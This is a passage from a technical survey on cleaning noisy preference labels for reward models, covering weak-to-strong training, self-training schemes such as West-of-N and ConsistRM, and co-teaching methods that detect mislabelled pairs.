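| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| ChatGPT preference data | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

Burns and colleagues leave open why reward modelling went so much worse than the language tasks. Random errors in the human test labels can't be the reason, because they shrink the accuracies of the weak teacher, its student and the strong model trained on human labels towards 50% by the same factor. If 25% of the test labels were wrong, accuracies of 70%, 72% and 80% would appear as 60%, 61% and 65%, and the student would still recover 20% of the gap between the other two.

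Two changes helped in the reward-modelling setting. One was to begin by training the student to predict the text of all the answers in the preference data, regardless of which ones people had preferred. This raised the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, although some of the answers may have come from people or stronger models, so the student may have gained knowledge as well as practice. The other was to stop training early. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping at the peak added about 5 points, and the two changes together brought the share recovered to 30–40%.

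Finding that peak required correct labels, so Burns and colleagues call this early stopping "cheating". A team could use its checked set to decide when to stop, but 5% of a ten-point gap is half a point of accuracy, which most checked sets are too small to detect. Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size improved the chess results but did not improve reward models.

### Mistakes surrounded by correct labels

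Larger students agreed with their teachers less often than smaller students did, on both language tasks and preference data, although they had more capacity to imitate. But agreement was often higher than the teacher's accuracy, which is only possible if the student repeats some of the teacher's mistakes.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain which of a teacher's mistakes a student can correct. Suppose ten pairs contain the same correct and false explanations of yellow leaves, worded differently each time. The teacher picks the correct explanation in nine pairs, but an odd turn of phrase leads it to pick the false one in the tenth. A student that treats paraphrases alike has to pick the same explanation in all ten. It fits the teacher's labels best by picking the correct one, which matches nine labels instead of one and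 corrects the teacher's mistake.

Their theorem puts a limit on the student's error rate. Let α be the share of examples the teacher mislabels, and d the share on which the student departs from the teacher's label. A further number, c, measures how much of the mislabelled group lies close to correctly labelled examples. If the student always gives neighbouring examples the same verdict, and some technical conditions hold, its error rate is at most

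d + α(1 − 1.5c).

With α = 20%, d = 15% and c = 0.9, the student is wrong at most 8% of the time. If c is 0 instead, the limit rises to 35%, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement on the teacher.

Lang and colleagues tried this on film reviews. Their teacher was a crude rule that called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and otherwise gave no label. The student used a pretrained model's representation of the whole text. Among the negative reviews that the rule labelled, where c was 0.85, the rule was wrong on 11% and the student on at most 4% in five training runs. Among the positive reviews that it labelled, where c was 0.50, the rule was wrong on 33% and the student on up to 35%.

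A student that only counted words could have copied the rule exactly, errors included, by giving weight to those two words and ignoring the rest. A bias toward length is just as easy to copy. If the teacher prefers a long, worse answer to a short, better one, it will usually make the same mistake on paraphrases of similar length, so the mislabelled pair has few correctly labelled neighbours. To avoid copying this mistake, the student would have to treat long and short versions of an answer alike, which the labels don't train it to do.

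*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this theory and emphasises examples that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. The better answer in a pair might, for instance, follow the instruction more closely and also get the chemistry right. A teacher that detects only the first difference still labels the pair correctly, and the student can learn the second from the labelled pair.

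### Mistakes the student cannot represent

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) study models that predict a number, such as a score, and measure error as the average squared difference from the correct number. They prove that the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit, which is the average squared difference between the student's scores and the teacher's.

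The proof treats each way of scoring answers as a point in space, with squared distance as the error:

1. The student can learn only certain scoring rules. Assume that the correct rule is among them, and that any mixture of two learnable rules is also learnable.
2. Training on the teacher's scores selects the learnable rule closest to the teacher's.
3. From there, the student could move slightly towards the correct rule, because the mixture is learnable. This cannot bring it closer to the teacher, since it is already as close as possible. The direction to the correct rule must therefore be at an angle of at least 90 degrees to the direction to the teacher.
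4. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the opposite side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two. The opposite side joins the teacher to the correct rule, so the teacher's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit.

We can apply this to a reward model that favors long answers. Suppose the teacher's score is the correct score plus 0.5 times the answer's length and 0.6 times some quirk left by its training. Length and quirk are both measured in standard deviations from their averages, and are unrelated to each other and to quality. The teacher's error is 0.5² + 0.6² = 0.61. If the student can represent length but not the quirk, its closest fit to the teacher drops the quirk and keeps the whole length bonus. The misfit is then 0.6² = 0.36, and the student's error is 0.5² = 0.25.

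The most accurate teacher therefore isn't always the best, as *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues. A second teacher with a length bonus of 0.6 and no quirk would have an error of only 0.36, but its student would inherit all of it. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the teacher with the smallest difference between error and misfit, which here correctly favours the first teacher (0.25 against 0.36). In their experiment on one set of molecules, this rule picked the teacher with the best student from eight teachers. A team choosing between filters would need checked data to apply the rule, because it depends on each teacher's true error.

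The theorem covers squared error, but developers usually train reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss, a form of cross-entropy. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, with an additional error term when mixtures of learnable rules are not learnable. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses the training process of a strong reward model that starts with prior knowledge and learns from a weak one.

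A student with more capacity than its teacher won't necessarily outperform it. If the student can reproduce the teacher exactly, the misfit is zero, and Burns and colleagues note that plain training on unlimited data should lead the student to imitate the teacher perfectly. A large misfit doesn't prove that the student has improved, either. When Charikar and colleagues used the better model as the teacher, the misfit matched how much accuracy the student lost. The same happened when both models had little pretraining data, because the simpler model had learned the better features.

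Both theories imply that a student can correct scattered or peculiar mistakes but will probably keep a simple, consistent bias. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies such biases directly and proposes a remedy for cases where weak-to-strong training fails. The problem may be worse with human labels. Burns and colleagues point out that their students had little practice imitating small models, whereas pretraining on human text could make human errors easy to imitate. A filter that has learned annotators' preference for longer responses would pass on this kind of error.

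### Later tests on reward models

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, repeated the experiment with open models and six public preference sets. For each set, they trained a teacher on half the labels, used it to relabel the other half, and trained a student on the relabeled half. The teachers had 1 billion (Llama) or 1.7 billion (Qwen) parameters, and the students had 8 billion. The table shows results from plain training, tested on held-out pairs from the same set.

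| Preference set | Llama: gain over teacher, in points | Llama: gap recovered | Qwen: gain over teacher, in points | Qwen: gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 1.71 | 32% | −3.06 | −88% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.13 | 99% | 0.45 | 173% |
| UltraFeedback | 1.74 | 73% | −0.41 | −89% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 3.09 | 123% | 1.48 | 161% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.91 | 146% | 0.82 | about 1,000% |
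| RAIL | 1.03 | 56% | −0.51 | −19% |

The students beat their teachers in nine of twelve cases and often recovered far more of the gap between teacher and ceiling than the 10% typical of OpenAI's reward models. One reason may be that the Llama models had already been trained as assistants, while OpenAI started from models that had only been pretrained. The largest percentages mean little, however, because they can come from tiny gaps. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen ceiling was less than a tenth of a point above the teacher.

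In five cases the student was more accurate than its ceiling model, which learned from the data set's original labels. Those labels contain mistakes, and the teacher may have removed some of the random ones. The comparison with the ceiling is the one that matters to a team that wants to clean data, because the ceiling is what it would get by leaving the labels alone. On average the students were 1.01 points less accurate than the ceiling, so relabelling everything with a weak model did slightly more harm than good. The test labels probably share some biases with the original training labels, which would favour the ceiling.

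Le and colleagues emphasise that success on one preference set may not carry over to others. When they tested the students on other sets of the same kind, accuracy fell an average of 6.37 points short of the ceiling. They attribute only 1.15 of those points to the weak labels. Most of the shortfall would have remained if the students had learned from the original labels, so it reflects training on a single preference set more than the use of weak teachers. The plainly trained students still beat their teachers in 22 of 24 such tests.

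One remedy they tested rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when those predictions contradict the teacher. On OpenAI's language tasks, this had raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and largest student. On preference data it beat plain training in only six of twelve cases, and left the student below its teacher in five. Le and colleagues developed a method that worked better. It penalises the student if its internal representations move far from those of the original pretrained model. On held-out pairs from the same set, these students never fell below their teachers and on average matched the ceiling. This supports the idea that the student's improvement comes from knowledge it had before it saw the labels.

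### When filtered labels are easier to outgrow

In most of these experiments, the teacher's verdict replaces the original label. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) does the same, using a weak reward model to decide which answer in each new pair counts as chosen. Agreement filtering also uses the annotators' labels, keeping a pair only when the filter's verdict matches the label. If the filter's errors are independent of the annotators', it keeps a pair the filter judged correctly with probability 1 − e and a pair it misjudged with probability e, where e is the annotators' error rate.

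In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, with 25% noise and a 70% accurate filter, the student therefore trains on 75 of the filter's mistakes after filtering, compared with 300 after relabelling. A student that copies the filter fits every label in both cases. One that judges by quality fits 87.5% of the labels after filtering and 70% after relabelling, so copying improves the fit less after filtering.

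Filtering should therefore make it easier for the stronger model to outgrow the filter's mistakes, especially when training is short. It does not help when those mistakes form a recognisable group, such as pairs in which the better answer is shorter, because every label left in that group is still wrong.

Selecting pairs by the teacher's confidence is less promising. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels with the highest confidence, on language tasks and chess. This helped when the teacher was about 60% accurate, but not once its accuracy reached 70–80%. *Trust Functions* (2026) treats the whole problem as finding out which weak labels are correct, and *DC-W2S* (2026) selects valuable subsets of weak labels to train reward models that judge reasoning steps in biology.

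A weak reward model can therefore clean data for a stronger one when the stronger model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining, the weak model's mistakes are hard to imitate, and training ends before the stronger model learns them. Even then, the original labels must be poor or scarce enough that the stronger model would do worse by learning from them directly. Suppose the stronger model would reach 80% accuracy with clean labels but only 74% with the noisy ones. If the weak model is 70% accurate, relabelling is worthwhile only when the stronger model recovers more than 40% of the gap between 70% and 80%. OpenAI's reward models did not recover that much even with both remedies.

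A checked set can show whether a student has become more accurate than its filter. Among 500 checked pairs, a 70% accurate filter misjudges about 150. If the student repeats nearly all of those mistakes, it has copied the filter. If it repeats 80% of them and agrees with 95% of the filter's correct verdicts, its accuracy is 72.5%. A separate count of the student's mistakes on pairs where the filter wrongly chose the longer answer would show whether the student has kept the filter's bias toward longer answers.

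The checked pairs may also help correct the student. On a selection of language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a strong model's internal features, using correct labels, and reached 72% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 78% when they fine-tuned the strong model on weak labels before training the classifier, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. A team could similarly train a reward model on filtered pairs and then refit only its final layer on the checked pairs, although a small checked set might produce a smaller gain.

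## Self-training on confident or extreme pairs

A team with only one reward model and no budget for more labels can have the model label new pairs and then train it on these pseudo-labels. The student then has the same pretraining as its teacher, so it lacks the advantage that helps a strong student outperform a weak teacher. Training on every pseudo-label would produce much the same model. Self-training schemes therefore keep only the pseudo-labels most likely to be right, or create pairs that are easy to label.

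### Keeping the confident labels

He and colleagues took eight public preference sets with about 700,000 pairs in total and hid most of the labels. Their reward model reads both answers together and gives a probability that each is the better one. The higher of the two probabilities is its confidence. The procedure, Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling, has four steps:

1. Train the model on the pairs that still have labels.
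2. Use it to label all the other pairs.
3. Keep the pseudo-labels with a confidence of at least 0.8 and add those pairs to the labelled ones.
4. Train the original language model afresh on the combined set, then return to step 2.

Each round relabels all the pairs and restarts training, so a pair can drop out or change its label, and an early mistake lasts only if the next model repeats it.

Llama3-8B started with one sixteenth of the labels (about 44,000) and Gemma-2B with a quarter (175,000). The table shows their average accuracy on RewardBench.

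| Training | Llama3-8B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled part only | 68.8% | 52.4% |
| After round 1 | 79.0% | 55.3% |
| After round 2 | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| After round 3 | 84.2% | 62.5% |
| All the original labels | 86.2% | 65.8% |

Three rounds of self-training closed 88% of the gap to full labelling for Llama and 76% for Gemma, but the gains soon shrank. He et al. suggest that the models had reached the limit of their learning capacity. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma scored three points higher when trained on all the labels. Gemma may have run out of new pseudo-labels, since its training set grew from 310,000 to 406,000 pairs in the second round but shrank slightly in the third.

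Llama's gains also depended on how few labels it started with. With a quarter of the labels and no self-training, it scored 83.7%. Self-training therefore raised its score about as much as 131,000 extra labels would have, but a team that already had those labels could have gained at most 2.5 points by labelling the rest. He and colleagues chose the smaller starting set to leave more room for improvement.

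Gemma failed to improve in one of RewardBench's four categories, the hard chat questions. It scored 50.0% before any preference training, 36.0% after training on the labelled part and 35.7% after three rounds of self-training. A score below 50% means that the model prefers the worse answer more often than the better one. He and colleagues explain that the benchmark's ordinary chat questions favour long answers and its hard ones favour short answers, so a small model that improves on one kind may get worse on the other. Training on all the original labels did not correct this preference either (Gemma scored 37.5%), so Gemma's own pseudo-labels were unlikely to do better. On the same questions, Llama rose from 40.8% to 64.0% in two rounds before slipping to 59.2%, so a more capable model can overcome some of its early mistakes.

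### How confidence depends on noise

A fixed confidence threshold can fail when the original labels are noisy, because uniform noise limits the margins a reward model can learn. If 25% of the labels are wrong, a model that fits them perfectly is never more than 75% confident, and a threshold of 0.8 would reject every pair. A pair would pass only if the model were overconfident.

Training on pseudo-labels raises the model's confidence further, because the pseudo-labels follow one consistent rule. The number of confident pseudo-labels for Llama rose from 51,000 in the first round to 247,000 in the second and 308,000 in the third, out of about 656,000 unlabeled pairs.

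To check whether this confidence was justified, He and colleagues compared Gemma's predicted probabilities with how often it was right. After three rounds the two matched more closely, especially at high confidence, which is good evidence that the model was not just becoming more sure of its mistakes overall. But the comparison covers all pairs together, and the average can look good even if a model is confident and usually wrong on one group, such as the hard chat questions.

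### Pairing the best answer with the worst

A team can also generate easy pairs instead of searching existing data for them. In *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes 64 answers to a prompt. A preference model then picks the best and worst through a knockout tournament, and these become a new training pair.

The experiment used the Reddit summaries collected by Stiennon and colleagues. Half of the human labels were used to train the preference model, and only the prompts were taken from the other half. A new reward model was then trained on equal amounts of human-labelled and generated pairs. The table compares this method with two simpler ways of making pairs. The win rate is how often the reward model's choice from 64 answers beat a single answer from the same language model, according to a separate model trained on held-out human labels.

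| Training data | Accuracy on human-labelled pairs | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human labels | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus pairs of two random answers | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus pairs of the best and a random answer | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus pairs of the best and the worst answer | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Naive self-training on random pairs was slightly harmful, while West-of-N raised accuracy by 1.6 points. Pace and colleagues found that West-of-N helped about as much as, or more than, adding the other half of the human labels.

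However, the new model was not more accurate than its teacher on this measure. The teacher, the preference model that ran the tournament, compares two answers side by side, while the new reward model scores each answer alone. Side-by-side comparison can be more accurate, and the teacher was already right on 72.5% of the human-labelled pairs. West-of-N is useful because it transfers the teacher's accuracy to a kind of model that developers can use in reinforcement learning, but this doesn't require the student to learn anything its teacher hadn't.

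### Why extreme pairs usually have the right label

Pace and colleagues prove that the best and worst answers are likely to be in the right order if the teacher's errors are always small. If the teacher's probability that one answer beats another is within d of the true probability for every prompt and pair of answers, then as the number of sampled answers grows without limit, the true probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one is at least 1 − 2d.

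The proof compares the pair the teacher selects with the pair that has the clearest true difference:

1. Assume that the better answer in the clearest pair wins with a true probability of 1. The teacher's probability for it is then at least 1 − d.
2. The teacher selects the pair with its highest probability, so its probability for the selected pair is also at least 1 − d.
3. The true probability for the selected pair can be at most d lower than the teacher's, so it is at least 1 − 2d.

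With d = 0.1, at least 80% of the labels would be right. But the premise is very strong, because d must be at least as large as the teacher's largest error on any pair. If the teacher gives a false explanation of yellow leaves a 95% chance of beating the correct one, and the true chance is 5%, then d is at least 0.9 and the theorem guarantees nothing. A teacher could make this mistake on one pair in a million and still have excellent average accuracy, so a checked set cannot establish the bound.

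Rare mistakes also matter more when a procedure searches for extremes. Sixty-four answers form 2,016 possible pairs, and West-of-N selects the pair the teacher is most confident about. If the teacher is wildly overconfident about one pair in a thousand, each prompt will have about two such pairs on average. Pace and colleagues recognise that selecting from a large enough pool could exploit the teacher's flaws, but they saw no sign of this with up to 64 answers. GPT-4's agreement with the generated labels rose as the pool grew.

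### Scarce labels and noisy labels

West-of-N helped in all six settings Pace and colleagues tried, but it helped more when the base model was more accurate. The gains were smaller on Anthropic's helpfulness data, for example, where the teacher was right on only 66.9% of pairs. This seems to conflict with the results of He and colleagues, whose Llama model improved by 15 points from a weak start and would have had little room to improve from a strong one.

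The difference may be that labels were scarce in one case and noisy in the other. Llama was trained on few preference pairs, but it had already learned a great deal in pretraining, and the confident pseudo-labels gave it more training in applying that knowledge. A model made inaccurate by noisy labels has often learned the wrong preferences, and its pseudo-labels repeat them. Pace and colleagues similarly attribute the smaller gains to noisy labels making the teacher's judgements less accurate. Self-training therefore helps more when the preference set is small than when it is badly labelled.

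Pace and colleagues also repeated the procedure. They used the improved reward model to train the language model by reinforcement learning, then built new pairs from the language model's new answers. Repeated rounds lowered accuracy on human-labelled pairs but improved the answers that the reward model selected from 64 candidates. They explain that the human-labelled summaries mostly came from other models, so accuracy on them may be a poor guide to how well the reward model judges answers from the language model it is helping to train.

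That is plausible, but models also judged the selected answers. If those models share a bias with the reward model, such as favoring longer summaries, the win rate can rise without any improvement that people would notice. Human ratings of the selected summaries after each round would help settle the question.

### Adding explanations

More recent methods use generative reward models, which write an analysis of both answers before giving a verdict. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) first trains a separate model to explain why a given answer is better, using about 40,500 pairs on which people had commented. This 14-billion-parameter model writes reasons for a million labelled pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model then learns to produce both reasons and verdicts.

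The team then runs three rounds of self-training. In each round, the reward model labels 750,000 new pairs from Stack Exchange by majority vote over several attempts at each pair. The explainer generates the reasons, and the team keeps the 500,000 pairs with the most confident labels. Keeping 300,000 or 700,000 gave worse results, presumably because the smaller set left out useful pairs and the larger one included too many wrong labels. Finally, the team trains the model on the pairs with human comments.

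It scored 85.7% on RM-Bench and 81.0% on JudgeBench, a test of models that act as judges. A generative model of the same size, trained on the million labels without explanations, scored 79.2% and 76.9%. Most of the difference seems to come from the explanations. When Wang, Mu and colleagues left out the explanations but kept the self-training, the model scored 80.4% on RM-Bench, only 1.2 points above the model without self-training. When the reward model wrote its own explanations for the new pairs, it scored 84.1%.

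GRAM-R² is only partly a case of a model improving on its own labels, because the explainer is larger than the reward model and learned from human comments. The explainer justifies whatever label it receives and doesn't check whether that label is correct. The team samples four explanations for each pair and selects the one most specific to that pair and label, but a wrong label can also have a specific and persuasive explanation.

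### Voting across training

A generative reward model can give different verdicts on the same pair each time it runs, and a majority vote removes some of this inconsistency. But as with annotators, voting amplifies whichever verdict the model gives more often. With eight verdicts and ties ignored, voting raises accuracy from 60% to 77% on one pair and lowers it from 40% to 23% on another.

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) labels each pair by combining the model's current verdicts with its earlier pseudo-labels. The model writes eight critiques of the pair, each ending in a verdict of +1 or −1. The method adds the average of these verdicts to the average of the pseudo-labels from earlier passes through the data. The sign of the sum is the new pseudo-label, and if the sum is zero, the pair gets no label for that pass. Reinforcement learning then rewards verdicts that match the pseudo-label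 and penalises those that don't. Critiques with matching verdicts earn a small bonus if they resemble the others.

Suppose that all earlier labels for a pair were +1, but only three of the eight new verdicts are. The new average is −0.25 and the old one is 1, so the sum is 0.75 and the label stays +1. Even eight opposing verdicts would only bring the sum to zero. This rule prevents sudden label changes, but it can also keep an early mistake from being corrected.

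The table shows average scores for Qwen3-8B on five benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with human labels | 72.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with majority-vote labels | 71.7% |
| ConsistRM | 73.5% |
| ConsistRM without the labels from earlier passes | 70.4% |

Without the earlier labels, the model ended up slightly worse than before training. With them, the share of pseudo-labels that matched the human labels rose from 80.25% to 91.5% during training. The model also became less sensitive to the order of the answers, which is the kind of error that voting should reduce. On RewardBench, the smaller Qwen3-4B gave the right verdict in both orders on 69.7% of pairs before training and 74.2% afterwards.

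Liang and colleagues used human labels to choose the training pairs, although they describe the method as free of human annotation. They removed every pair on which all eight of the model's verdicts matched the human label. A team without labels could not do this, because it could not tell a pair with eight right verdicts from a pair with eight wrong ones.

### When agreement becomes the goal

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems by majority vote, counting the model's own most common answer as correct. Performance rose early in training but collapsed when training continued.

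This can happen because the reward measures agreement among the model's answers. At the start, agreement is a fairly good sign of correctness, but the model can also earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every problem. A reward model trained this way could learn to always prefer the first of two answers, so its votes would be unanimous but useless for judging quality. Swapping the order of the answers would expose that shortcut, but not a consistent preference for longer answers.

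Rewarding confidence carries a similar risk. Liang and colleagues replaced the bonus for similar critiques with one for critiques in which the model was confident of its words. Qwen3-4B's score on JudgeBench fell from 56.1% to 50.3% with one measure of confidence and 51.2% with another, close to the 50.0% it scored before training. They attribute the drop to the model becoming overconfident in wrong statements. In their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem that feedback becomes more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence.

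### Gains without new judgements

Self-training can improve a reward model without new judgements because the model is more accurate on some pairs than on others. Clear pairs are easy to label, and a student trained on them can learn about differences between the responses that the teacher did not use, just as it can with a separate weak teacher. This may help the student on closer pairs.

New pairs can also cover kinds of questions that the labelled set lacked. He and colleagues applied their method to PairRM, a small existing reward model, using only its own pseudo-labels on a new collection of pairs. Its accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions rose from 39.8% to 88.9% in three rounds. They suggest that its original training included too little safety data. Such a large gain is surprising for a model that began below 50%. It must have learned something from its confident labels that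 its initial judgments on the safety questions did not reflect. On the hard chat questions, its accuracy fell from 53.3% to 43.0%.

Another benefit of West-of-N is that it trains the reward model on answers similar to those it will later score, because both come from the same language model. Pace and colleagues found that this language model was orders of magnitude more likely to write the generated summaries than the ones in the human-labelled pairs.

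None of this corrects a mistake the model makes confidently and consistently. Suppose a teacher's score is an answer's true quality plus 0.5 times its length, where quality and length are unrelated and measured in standard deviations. If the team labels random pairs with this score, about 15% of the labels will be wrong. If it pairs the best with the worst of 64 answers, practically every label will be right, because the gap in quality is so large. But the chosen answer will also be about 2.1 standard deviations longer than the rejected one on average.

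A student that trains on these pairs can therefore learn the length bonus from correct labels, and it would again be wrong on about 15% of new random pairs. Sampling 1,000 answers instead of 64 would make the labels even more accurate but would not change the bonus.

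## Finding wrong labels during training

Self-training produces new labels, but a team with a large, noisy dataset needs to know which of its existing labels to trust. A reward model that has finished training on those labels can be bad at identifying the wrong ones, because it may have memorised some of them. Several methods therefore look for wrong labels during training.

### What a high loss means

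Networks tend to fit patterns that many examples share before they memorise exceptions. Suppose 100 pairs each contain a correct explanation and a false one, and 20 of the labels are wrong. Eighty labels push the model towards scoring correct explanations higher and 20 push it the other way, which leaves a net push of 60 labels towards the general rule. Only the mislabelled pair itself pushes the model to memorise its wrong label, so the model learns the rule first, and for a while the wrong labels have a high loss.

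Choosing pairs by their loss is a form of margin filtering, because the pairs with the lowest loss have the largest margins. A loss above log 2 (about 0.69) means that the model ranks the two responses in the opposite order from the label. Unlike earlier filters, this one uses a model that is still in training and chooses pairs again in every batch.

A correct label can also have a high loss if the model has not yet learned what makes the answer better, for example that a short refusal is better than a long and dangerous reply. If annotators mislabel most examples of one type, such as 70 of 100 drug questions, the model learns the wrong preference first, and the 30 correct labels have the high loss.

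Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, averaged the loss of each HH-RLHF pair over several passes through the data. They trained one reward model on the half with the lowest loss and another on the half with the highest, then used each to train a language model. GPT-4 judged the language models' answers. On helpfulness, the low-loss half led to 40.7% wins and 21.6% losses, the full data to 32.0% and 25.0%, and the high-loss half to 20.3% and 30.0%. But on harmlessness, even the high-loss half led to more wins (34.0%) than losses (20.0%), which suggests that it still contained useful labels.

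Loss is least useful for finding wrong labels when the two answers are close in quality. *ROPO* calculates how accurate a model must be before its loss can separate right labels from wrong ones. Suppose careful judges would prefer the better answer 60% of the time, and 30% of the labels are then flipped. A model that fits these labels perfectly gives the right label a probability of 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.54 and the wrong one 0.46, so errors of 0.04 in the model's probabilities can give both labels the same loss. If judges would prefer the better answer 95% of the time, the errors would have to reach 0.18 to do this.

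### Two models that choose for each other

Zhang, Jing and colleagues' method, Collaborative Reward Modeling, trains two reward models that choose pairs for each other, so that neither filters its own training data:

1. At the start of each pass through the data, sort the pairs by margin so that training begins with the clearest ones.
2. In each batch, calculate both models' losses on every pair.
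3. Update the first model on the pairs with the lowest loss under the second model, and the second on those with the lowest loss under the first.
4. After training, keep whichever model does better on held-out pairs.

Each model passes on 80% of a batch, or 70% when 40% of the labels are flipped. The exchange comes from Co-teaching, a 2018 method for learning from noisy labels, but the sorting is new. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for models with 3 billion parameters, with plain training first and the collaborative method second.

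| Training set | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 66.5% → 77.6% | 65.8% → 76.2% | 64.4% → 74.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.8% → 74.6% | 70.2% → 74.0% | 66.5% → 72.1% |
| Skywork-Reward | 83.9% → 86.2% | 69.4% → 78.8% | 60.6% → 69.4% |

The best evidence that the method protects against wrong labels comes from Skywork-Reward, a carefully curated set, where the gain rises from about two points to nine as more labels are flipped. On HH-RLHF the gain is just as large without added flips. HH-RLHF already contains many errors, which could explain this, but the baseline score may also be wrong. The paper lists identical scores in every category for plain training on unaltered HH-RLHF and on UltraFeedback with 40% flips, so one of those rows is probably a copying mistake.

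Further tests on HH-RLHF, with 40% of the labels flipped, measured parts of the method separately. A single model that chose its own low-loss pairs scored 67.6%, and two models that chose pairs for each other without sorting scored 72.3%. But one model that trained on the sorted pairs without removing any scored 71.5%, achieving about 70% of the full method's gain over plain training. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the order of the pairs rather than from finding wrong labels.

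The gain was also uneven. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions rose from 72.5% to 86.2%, but accuracy on its hard chat questions fell from 44.1% to 34.9%. As He and colleagues noted, the hard chat questions favour short answers, so both models may have learned the same preference for long answers and removed the labels that contradicted it.

The collaborative method was only slightly better than plain training at finding the planted errors. Zhang, Jing and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, then checked the 40% of pairs with the highest loss. With the collaborative method, 83% of those pairs had flipped labels, compared with 78% for a model trained normally on all the labels. Removing those pairs would leave about 11% and 15% of the remaining labels wrong, respectively. Random flips are presumably the easiest errors to find this way, because nothing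 in the text predicts them and a model can fit them only by memorising them.

*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models for robot tasks, using labels that each compare two short stretches of movement. The models differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the data. The first model chooses low-loss pairs for the second to train on, the second for the third, and the third for the first. The robot also learns directly from one to three expert demonstrations. With 40% of the labels flipped, it succeeded in up to 90% of attempts, far more often than with earlier methods given the same demonstrations.

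### Why peers need different errors

In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs with 25% noise, the model misjudges 300 pairs, of which 225 have right labels and 75 have wrong ones. If the model chooses its own training pairs by keeping those whose labels it agrees with, it drops all 225 right labels and keeps all 75 wrong ones. Suppose a second model, also with 70% accuracy but with independent errors, chooses the pairs instead. It judges 210 of the 300 pairs correctly and keeps about 158 right labels from them. It misjudges the other 90 and keeps about 22 wrong labels. The first model then trains on mostly right labels for the pairs it had misjudged.

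The benefit shrinks as the two models share more mistakes. If the second model shares a proportion s of the first model's mistakes, it passes on right labels in proportion to (1 − e)(1 − s) and wrong ones in proportion to es. Right labels stay in the majority only if s is less than 1 − e, which is 75% at 25% noise and 60% at 40% noise. This limit applies to each type of question separately. If both models misjudge every drug question, s is 1 for those questions and the exchange doesn't help with them.

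Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell proved in 1998 that under certain conditions two learners can improve each other from a weak start. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, they consider examples with two separate descriptions, which they call views. For a web page, one view might be the words on the page and the other the words in links that point to it. The theorem has three main conditions:

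- Either view alone is enough to classify an example correctly.
- The views are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true class is known, one view provides no further information about the other.
- A learner could learn the correct rule for the second view even from randomly flipped labels.

Given these conditions, a predictor on the first view that is only slightly better than chance is enough to learn the correct rule, provided there are enough unlabelled examples. The predictor labels the examples, and a second learner trains on those labels using only the other view. Within each class, the predictor's mistakes are independent of the second view, so the second learner can treat them as random label flips and still learn the correct rule.

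Two reward models trained on the same pairs do not meet the independence condition. They take the same text as input, so any feature that misleads one is also available to the other, and they learn from the same wrong labels. Different starting weights and data orders may make them memorise different pairs, which is why the exchange can catch scattered flips, but there is no reason for these differences to make the models disagree about a bias that runs through all the labels. Training can also make the models more alike, since each learns from the other's choices. A programming task comes closer to providing two views, because one model could be given the code and the other only the results of running it.

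Using different base models should make errors less alike, but the evidence is mixed. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model paired with a Qwen model of similar size scored 78.8% on RewardBench, against 77.6% for two Llamas and 77.2% for two Qwens. With larger models, a Llama and a Qwen scored 85.1%, compared with 81.2% for two Llamas and 86.2% for two Qwens, so using the better base model for both apparently helped more than mixing them.

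A team can measure how much two models' errors overlap on a set of checked pairs. If each model is right on 70% of 500 pairs, each is wrong on 150. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 45 of the same pairs. If both are wrong on 120, they share 80% of their mistakes, which is too many when 25% of the labels are wrong.

### Voting on preference strength

Another way to check a label is to combine the scores of several reward models. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* trains ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders, then averages their ten margins for each pair and calls the result the preference strength. A strongly negative value means the models tend to contradict the label, while a value near zero suggests the answers are close or the models disagree.

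Training on the 20% of pairs with the lowest strength harmed a reward model, and reversing their labels helped. A model trained only on the next 20%, where strength was near zero, did about as well as guessing. Researchers can therefore use strength to choose a different treatment for each group, such as reversing the labels in the first and making them less definite in the second.

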